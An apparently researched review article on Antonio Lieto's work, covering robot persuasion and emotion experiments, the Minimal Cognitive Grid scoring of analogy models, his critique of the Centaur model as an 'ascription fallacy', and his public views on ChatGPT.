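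In a questionnaire afterwards, sceptics who had heard framing or the appeal to authority agreed more with the statement in question than sceptics who had not. Those who had heard the appeal to the majority agreed less than those who had not. These groups are too small to rank the techniques, because in a group of four, one person's answer on the ten-point scale can move the average by more than two points. Augello and her colleagues called this part of the analysis partial, but still suggested dropping the appeal to the majority, which they said had also failed in earlier work on news and shopping recommendations.

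The test of open-mindedness is more reliable because it involved all the participants. They rated how much playing the allergic person had helped them reconsider their earlier views, and the average was above 7.5 out of 10 with the open-minded robot and lower with the other version. But most of them already accepted the rules, so a high rating doesn't mean that InfoRob had persuaded them. Only the open-minded version gave a practical suggestion, and people may have valued that more than the attitude behind it.

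### Robots that show emotion

Lieto's next robot studies used NAO, a small humanoid that can speak, gesture and change the colour of its eyes. In *Can empathy affect the attribution of mental states to robots?*, Gena, Manini and colleagues (2023), all then at Turin, had 32 master's students in computing solve a crossword with NAO's help. For half of them, NAO began to malfunction after five minutes. It said it was afraid and begged the student not to tell the programmer, who would erase its memory to remove a virus.

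Afterwards, 12 of the 16 students who saw the malfunction said that NAO seemed capable of feeling emotions, compared with 6 of the other 16. On a questionnaire about the robot's mind, the first group also rated its emotion about twice as high (5.75 against 2.87 out of 10), but there was no significant difference in the scores for perception, imagination, desires or thinking. Gena and her colleagues reported a 3% probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference in the yes-or-no answers. An exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about 7%.

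They suggested that empathy with a robot may lead people to credit it with a mind. However, NAO had told one group it was afraid, and those students may simply have believed it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A poor internet connection also slowed the robot's replies in the control group, where six students thought something had gone wrong.

In *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (2025), Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues asked whether a robot is more persuasive when it responds to the user's emotions. Lieto, by then at Salerno and still with ICAR-CNR, was one of the 11 authors. Nine of his co-authors were at Turin, and the tenth, Manuel Striani, was at the University of Eastern Piedmont.

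NAO interviewed university students for 15 to 20 minutes about how they studied, and recommended enough sleep and moderate amounts of coffee. In the adaptive version, software transcribed each answer, translated it into English and passed it to DEGARI 2.0, a program that Lieto and Pozzato had helped develop. DEGARI looks for words linked to eight basic emotions and uses TCL, their logic for combining concepts, to identify compound ones. NAO's next line had eight versions. The robot spoke the one that matched the emotion, and its eyes changed colour. The team had written these versions beforehand with ChatGPT, because generating them during the conversation took more than ten seconds and often changed the meaning. The control group heard a neutral script from a robot with its eye lights off.

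Of 42 students, 27 had the adaptive robot and 15 the neutral one. The team excluded eight interviews, all from the adaptive group, five for technical faults and three because DEGARI had misread the student's emotions too often. This left 19 students in the adaptive group and 15 in the neutral group. Because the exclusions were all from one group, the final groups were no longer strictly random.

The adaptive robot was not clearly more persuasive. Students' views on sleep did not change significantly. Agreement that moderate caffeine helps academic performance rose from 2.9 to 3.6 out of 7 in the adaptive group. Buracchio and her colleagues called this rise significant, but their p-value was 0.158, above the usual limit of 0.05. The students also did not speak more emotionally or reveal more about themselves over the whole conversation. Eight of the 27 students in the adaptive group said they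 might change how they studied, compared with none of the 15 in the control group.

This null result doesn't rule out a persuasive effect of ordinary size. Groups of 19 and 15 give a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one standard deviation or more, which is very large for a short conversation. A null result from such a small sample also can't support the team's suggestion that people may respond to robots through different mental mechanisms from those they use with other people.

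Participants attributed more thought, emotion and intention to the adaptive robot, and rated it higher for emotional responsiveness (29.1 against 22.3) and for understanding and trust (19.4 against 15.5). However, some of the published statistics are inconsistent. The team reported a p-value of 0.048 for intention, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.25, which is not significant. The other differences remain significant after the same check, though several are weaker than reported.

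It is also unclear what caused these effects. The adaptive robot had emotional lines and coloured eyes, which some participants mentioned, and the control robot had neither. A robot that expressed emotions at random, with the same lights, would have been a better comparison. Without one, the study can't show that matching the user's emotions matters more than expressing emotion at all.

### Asking a language model to check itself

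Lieto has also supervised an experiment on a language model. In *Eliciting metaknowledge in Large Language Models*, Longo, Mongiovi, Bulla and Lieto (2025) asked whether such a model can correct its mistakes by using metaknowledge, which is knowledge about its own knowledge of a task. They regard it as a step towards metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. Carmelo Fabio Longo works in Catania at ISTC, the National Research Council's institute for cognitive sciences and technologies.

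Longo and his colleagues call their method EXAR, for "exclusive autoregressive fine-tuning". Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, and EXAR does this in several stages. The trained model answers a question and is then prompted to judge whether its answer is admissible. If it rejects the answer, it is prompted to try again. They tested the method on question answering with Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model that Meta released in 2023 and that is far weaker than current ones.

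Better answers from such a procedure would not be enough to show that the model can assess its own knowledge. The improvement could come from retrying alone, so a fair comparison would allow an ordinary model equally many retries without the self-check. The same model also produces and judges the answers, so whatever led it to a wrong answer may also lead it to accept that answer.

Psychologists usually measure metacognition by how closely people's reports about their own performance match the performance itself. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) warns that language models can appear to improve on such measures because of the wording of the prompt or the peculiarities of a benchmark. With one model and one kind of task, either is hard to rule out. Other evidence suggests that the ability exists but is patchy. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring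 and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) note that language models can sometimes report the strategies they actually use to solve a task, but at other times seem unable to recognise them.

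## Lieto's case that language models do not explain human thought

Lieto's main philosophical claim is that a program does not explain human thought just because its output matches that of humans. Even a language model that always reported its strategies correctly might use strategies quite different from people's. Lieto made the general case for this claim in *Cognitive Design for Artificial Minds* (2021), before ChatGPT existed, and has since applied it to language models.

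### Functional and structural models

A functional model reproduces what a natural system does, by whatever mechanism works. A structural model must also have internal mechanisms that resemble the natural ones. An airplane is a functional model of a bird because it flies, but studying its engines doesn't show how a bird's muscles and feathers work.

Lieto (2022), in *Analyzing the Explanatory Power of Bionic Systems With the Minimal Cognitive Grid*, argued that a program's humanlike behavior supports a theory of the mind only if the program contains the mechanism that the theory proposes. AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, but its designers did not base it on a theory of how people play, so its victories can't support such a theory.

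A fully structural model is impossible, since it would have to copy the natural system in every physical detail. Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, two founders of cybernetics, joked in 1945 that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. Lieto therefore treats "functional" and "structural" as the two ends of a continuum. The closer a model is to the structural end, the more of the mind it can explain.

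*Cognitive Design for Artificial Minds* was well received, though mostly by people close to its subject. Paolo Petricca (2021) praised its breadth and clarity in a review and recommended it to readers who already know AI or cognitive science. Its publisher, Routledge, printed endorsements from Ron Sun, whose CLARION architecture Lieto had worked with, and from Gärdenfors, who had hosted Lieto at Lund. According to Routledge, three researchers from the United States and Britain discussed the book with Lieto online in June 2021, with Chella as moderator.

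### The Minimal Cognitive Grid

The book also introduced the Minimal Cognitive Grid, a method for rating how far an artificial system can explain a natural one. Lieto condensed it from seven criteria that the roboticist Barbara Webb had proposed for robots modelled on animals. The grid has three dimensions:

- The functional/structural ratio compares the parts of a system that merely do the job with the parts that work as the natural system does. A lower ratio is better.
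- Generality is the range of different tasks the system can do.
- Performance match is how closely its results resemble those of people, including its mistakes and the time it takes.

Lieto described the resulting evaluation as "nonsubjective". Petricca reported that the grid emerges as the most complete of the six tests of intelligent systems compared in the book, and that DUAL PECCS does very well on the grid. Lieto designed both, so others need to confirm these results. In a sign of outside interest, PhilArchive's page for *The Minimal Cognitive Grid* (2022) lists a 2024 conference paper by Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and James Oswald, "The Minimal Cognitive Grid+".

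In *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, Lieto and Alessio Donvito, of the University of Bari, turned the grid into formulas. They rated four kinds of system: the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a program built on the structure-mapping theory of analogy; CogSketch, which applies SME to drawings; METCL, Lieto's own metaphor system; and a group of language models, the newest of which was GPT-4o, from 2024. They noted that nobody had yet systematically tested newer models such as GPT-5.2 on these tasks.

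They took six constraints from two theories of how people understand analogies and metaphors, and gave each constraint a weight. The first four come from structure-mapping theory and the last two from the view that a metaphor creates a new category.

| Constraint | Weight | SME and CogSketch | METCL | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each item has one counterpart | 0.1 | yes | no | no |
| Matching relations connect matching items | 0.1 | yes | no | no |
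| Whole systems of relations preferred | 0.3 | yes | no | no |
| New inferences about the target | 0.1 | yes | no | yes |
| Target placed in a new category | 0.3 | no | yes | no |
| Only relevant traits carried over | 0.1 | no | yes | no |
| **Total (*S*)** | | **0.6** | **0.4** | **0.1** |

*S* is the total weight of the constraints that a system implements. The functional/structural ratio is

*FSR* = (1 − *S*) / (*S* + 0.01)

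where the 0.01 prevents division by zero. For METCL, *S* is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the ratio is 0.6 / 0.41, or about 1.46. The language models have a ratio of 0.9 / 0.11, or about 8.2. To combine the ratio with the other two dimensions, Donvito and Lieto converted it to a score between 0 and 1, equal to 1 / (1 + *FSR*). METCL gets 0.407, which is almost the same as *S* itself, so the ratio adds little to the simple sum.

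They scored each system's generality on four mental abilities (quantitative knowledge, reasoning, vision and language) and on sensing and movement. Sensing and movement count for half the total. METCL gets half marks for reasoning and language and zero for the rest, for a generality score of 0.125.

For performance match, accuracy is scored as 1 / (1 + |Δ|), where Δ is the gap between the system's performance and people's, so a system scores the same whether it outperforms people or falls short by a given amount. Human judges gave METCL's metaphors an average of 5.99 out of 10. Donvito and Lieto had no ratings of metaphors by people, so they compared this average with a perfect 10. The gap of 0.401 gives a score of 0.714.

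The structural part counts for half of the overall score, and the other two parts count for a quarter each. METCL's overall score is therefore 0.5 × 0.407 + 0.25 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 0.714, or 0.413.

| System | Structure | Generality | Performance match | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogSketch | 0.606 | 0.125 | 0.923 | 0.565 |
| SME | 0.606 | 0.063 | 0.923 | 0.549 |
| METCL | 0.407 | 0.125 | 0.714 | 0.413 |
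| Language models (average) | 0.109 | 0.500 | 0.578 | 0.324 |

The ranking stayed the same when Donvito and Lieto gave the three dimensions equal weight. It changed only when they also cut sensing and movement to a fifth of the generality score, which put the language models above METCL (0.496 against 0.440). They called this paradoxical and took it as a sign that equal weights suit the grid's purpose less well, which comes close to choosing the weights for the ranking they produce.

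The choice of constraints also determines much of the ranking. METCL gets the full 0.4 available for the category theory, and SME gets the full 0.6 for structure-mapping. SME's lead on structure therefore reflects the weights and is not evidence that it is closer to the human mind.

The language models' low structural score depends on two uncertain judgments. Donvito and Lieto called it an open question whether these models prefer whole systems of relations, though they thought the evidence leaned against it. They also considered it open whether the models form new categories to understand metaphors, but scored both constraints as "no". Together the two constraints account for 0.6 of the weight, and a "yes" on both would put the language models first overall, at about 0.62.

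The language models passed only one constraint, which concerns making new inferences. Donvito and Lieto acknowledged that the models do not make such inferences in the way structure-mapping theory describes, but gave them the point because their outputs look equivalent. Elsewhere, Lieto rejects inferring mechanism from output in this way. METCL meets this constraint according to the paper's text, but not according to its table.

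The scores for human-like mistakes have a similar inconsistency. SME and CogSketch solved the equivalent of 55 of 60 puzzles in a standard visual reasoning test, and failed on ones that people also find hard. According to the text, the language model Llama also did worse on harder puzzles, as people do, but it gets no credit for this in the table. With that credit, its performance match on the test would be about 0.94, slightly above that of SME and CogSketch. But the average for language models would rise only to 0.63, and they would still come last.

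### Centaur and the ascription fallacy

Lieto's most direct dispute is over Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in 2025 as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on text transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contained more than ten million human choices.

They argue that a unified theory should predict behaviour in every kind of task, and that Centaur predicts people's choices across many of them, often better than models that psychologists built for a single task. It still predicts those choices when experimenters change the story around a task. The uncertainty in its predictions accounts for 87% of the variation in people's response times, compared with 77% for the specialised models. Its internal states also predict activity in the human brain better than those of the original Llama.

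In reply, Lieto and four co-authors argued in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito et al., 2026) that such claims rest on an "ascription fallacy". People commit this fallacy when they see a program perform like a human, assume that it works like one, and explain its output with theories of the human mind. Lieto and his co-authors accepted that Centaur is an excellent predictor. But its developers trained it to match human choices, so its success is unsurprising, and many different mechanisms could produce the same choices.

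Their test case was the two-step task, which Binz and colleagues had also used. A player first chooses one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. The player then chooses one of two aliens, who may give treasure with a probability that changes slowly. If a rocket goes to its less usual planet and the player finds treasure there, a player who repeats what worked will take the same rocket again, while one who thinks about the routes will take the other rocket, because it usually flies to that planet. Most people mix the two strategies.

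Da Pelo and colleagues drew four constraints from research on this task: learning from each reward, planning with knowledge of the routes, keeping information in memory, and having a limited memory. They credited Centaur only with keeping information in memory, which gave it an *S* of 0.17. Its performance match was very high (0.96), but its overall score was 0.42.

Two of the refusals are open to question. Centaur failed on learning because its network's weights do not change during the task. But its prompt contains the results of all earlier rounds, so it can adjust its next choice, and it isn't obvious that learning has to happen in the weights. Centaur failed on planning because its architecture has no explicit component for the routes, but the team did not examine the network to see whether it had learned to represent them anyway.

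#### The behavioural comparison

The team then tested whether ordinary language models could predict human choices in this task as well as Centaur, without its special training. They used negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the option the person chose. Guessing at random between two options scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.51, equivalent to giving the human choice a typical probability of about 60%. Five general models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, better than a specialised psychological model (0.61) and the original Llama 3.1 (0.63). The best of the five, Llama 4 Maverick, was not significantly worse than Centaur (*p* = 0.095), but the other four were.

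This comparison is weaker than it appears from the scores. The general models could consult a file showing which choices would produce treasure in the current round, which a player can't know in advance. When the team removed that information, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.669 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.688, barely better than guessing. The team also described the comparison as approximate because they had to estimate the general models' probabilities by asking each question 150 times, whereas Centaur's came directly from the model. The test therefore doesn't show that untrained models can do what Centaur does with the same information.

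Even a fair tie would show only that Centaur's success is not unique. It would not settle the dispute, because someone who believes that Centaur thinks like a person could say the same of the other language models.

#### The brain-imaging comparison

The researchers also asked language models to produce numbers for the activity of 14 brain regions at each decision, and compared the numbers with scans of people doing the task. The average correlation was 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.86 for GPT-5.1. Centaur's best published correlation was about 0.37.

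These figures measure different things, as Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledged. They showed the models an example of typical activity in the 14 regions. Because some regions are consistently more active than others, a model could score well by repeating the example every time. Binz and colleagues used Centaur's internal states to predict how activity within each region changed during the task, and a model that repeated one set of numbers would fail that test completely. Da Pelo and colleagues' experiment does support the narrower point that a high correlation across brain regions is poor evidence of a brain-like process.

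### Explaining without resembling

The problems with these experiments do not undermine Lieto's basic argument, because it is a point of logic that the same behaviour can have different causes. Whether a model can still explain something about human thought when its behaviour has different causes from human behaviour is a separate question.

Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, argued that it can. They distinguished between explaining how something could happen and explaining how it actually does. They illustrated the first with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated cities. Schelling placed two kinds of counter on a grid and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own kind. The grid became segregated even when he required only a third of a counter's neighbours to match it. The model is far simpler than a real city,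 but its result undermined the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice.

Language models could serve the same purpose in linguistics. Some linguists hold that children could not learn grammar from what they hear without inborn knowledge of language. If a model without such knowledge learns the grammar, that counts against the claim, however little the model resembles a child. The evidence so far is mixed. Models trained on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of 13, have done well on grammar tests, but many of the best were trained on the same text hundreds of times or more. Other researchers have found that language models learn some patterns absent from human languages more easily than patterns that occur in them.

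Suzuki and Sugawara agreed with Lieto that current language models do not explain how people use language, and they too described a continuum, but they differ from him on the value of models at its functional end. In 2025 Lieto said that we learn nothing about how our cognition works from generative AI. That is too strong if a language model can be used to refute a claim about what human learning requires. Lieto's earlier article on bionic systems allows for a milder view, since it argued that an artificial part does not explain the tissue it replaces but can still reveal something about the living parts connected to it.

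### ChatGPT, parrots and logic

Lieto has also made his case to wider audiences. In 2023, *Sono solo parole* ("They are only words"), which he wrote with Tommaso Caselli and Malvina Nissim of the University of Groningen and Viviana Patti of Turin, explained ChatGPT to Italian readers. They described it as a functional system that usually produces the same kind of output as a person by completely different means. It has only a statistical substitute for the idea of truth, so it can invent facts and references, and they said this weakness was worst in logic, even elementary logic. They added that it does not learn language as a child does, through contact with other people.

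Cornelio Marí (2025) interviewed Lieto for a Mexican education journal in the article *La revolución tecnológica de la inteligencia artificial, sus límites y su potencial*. Lieto recalled an old Italian television poll in which people named the parrot as the most intelligent animal because it can talk. In his view, people make the same mistake about language models, which produce words without really understanding them.

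Lieto advised teachers to use these systems only for subjects they already know, so they can spot made-up information, and to remember that the systems are weak at logical reasoning. He thought students should do exercises in class instead of at home, because teachers can't tell who has done the homework. He gives his students a language model adapted to his course, but only for revision after they have studied. Asked whether AI could reduce educational inequality in Latin America, he said he did not know, and that it tends to widen the gap between those with and without internet access.

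The remark about logic is out of date. "Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. A separate program checks every step of such a proof by strict rules, so a plausible but invalid argument fails. The checker uses the kind of symbolic logic that Lieto contrasts with language models, but it only accepts or rejects steps, and the agents had to write them.

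The proof doesn't affect his central claim, because a model may prove theorems differently from a mathematician, just as a faster airplane is no more like a bird. His advice to check answers against what one already knows also remains sound as long as models sometimes produce made-up facts.

Other parts of his case do depend on how well the models perform. Donvito and Lieto concluded that language models do not match items one to one partly because GPT-4 and similar models made mistakes when the researchers added distracting answers or reworded the question. A newer model that avoided those mistakes would remove that evidence, though it would not prove that the model reasons as people do.

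His statement that the mechanisms are "completely" different needs evidence from inside the models. The usual method of training neural networks has no clear counterpart in the brain, which is some evidence for his view. But Suzuki and Sugawara cited 2019 work that found that some language models represent the grammatical structure of a sentence internally. That falls well short of a human mechanism, but it suggests that the difference may be partial.

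### Risk and regulation

In the 2023 paper, Caselli, Lieto and their colleagues wrote that ChatGPT's lack of human-like abilities should help people see that some "apocalyptic" warnings are forced. This doesn't follow by Lieto's own distinction, because what a system can do, and therefore what harm it can cause, does not depend on whether it works as people do.

They took other risks seriously, including disinformation, abusive text, social bias, effects on jobs and the environmental cost of training. They also criticised the treatment of workers who removed toxic content by hand, some of whom were paid less than two dollars an hour. They wanted national and supranational institutions to exercise control and intervene to preserve public research on open language technology, but proposed no particular rules. In the 2025 interview, Lieto did not discuss regulation or catastrophic risk.
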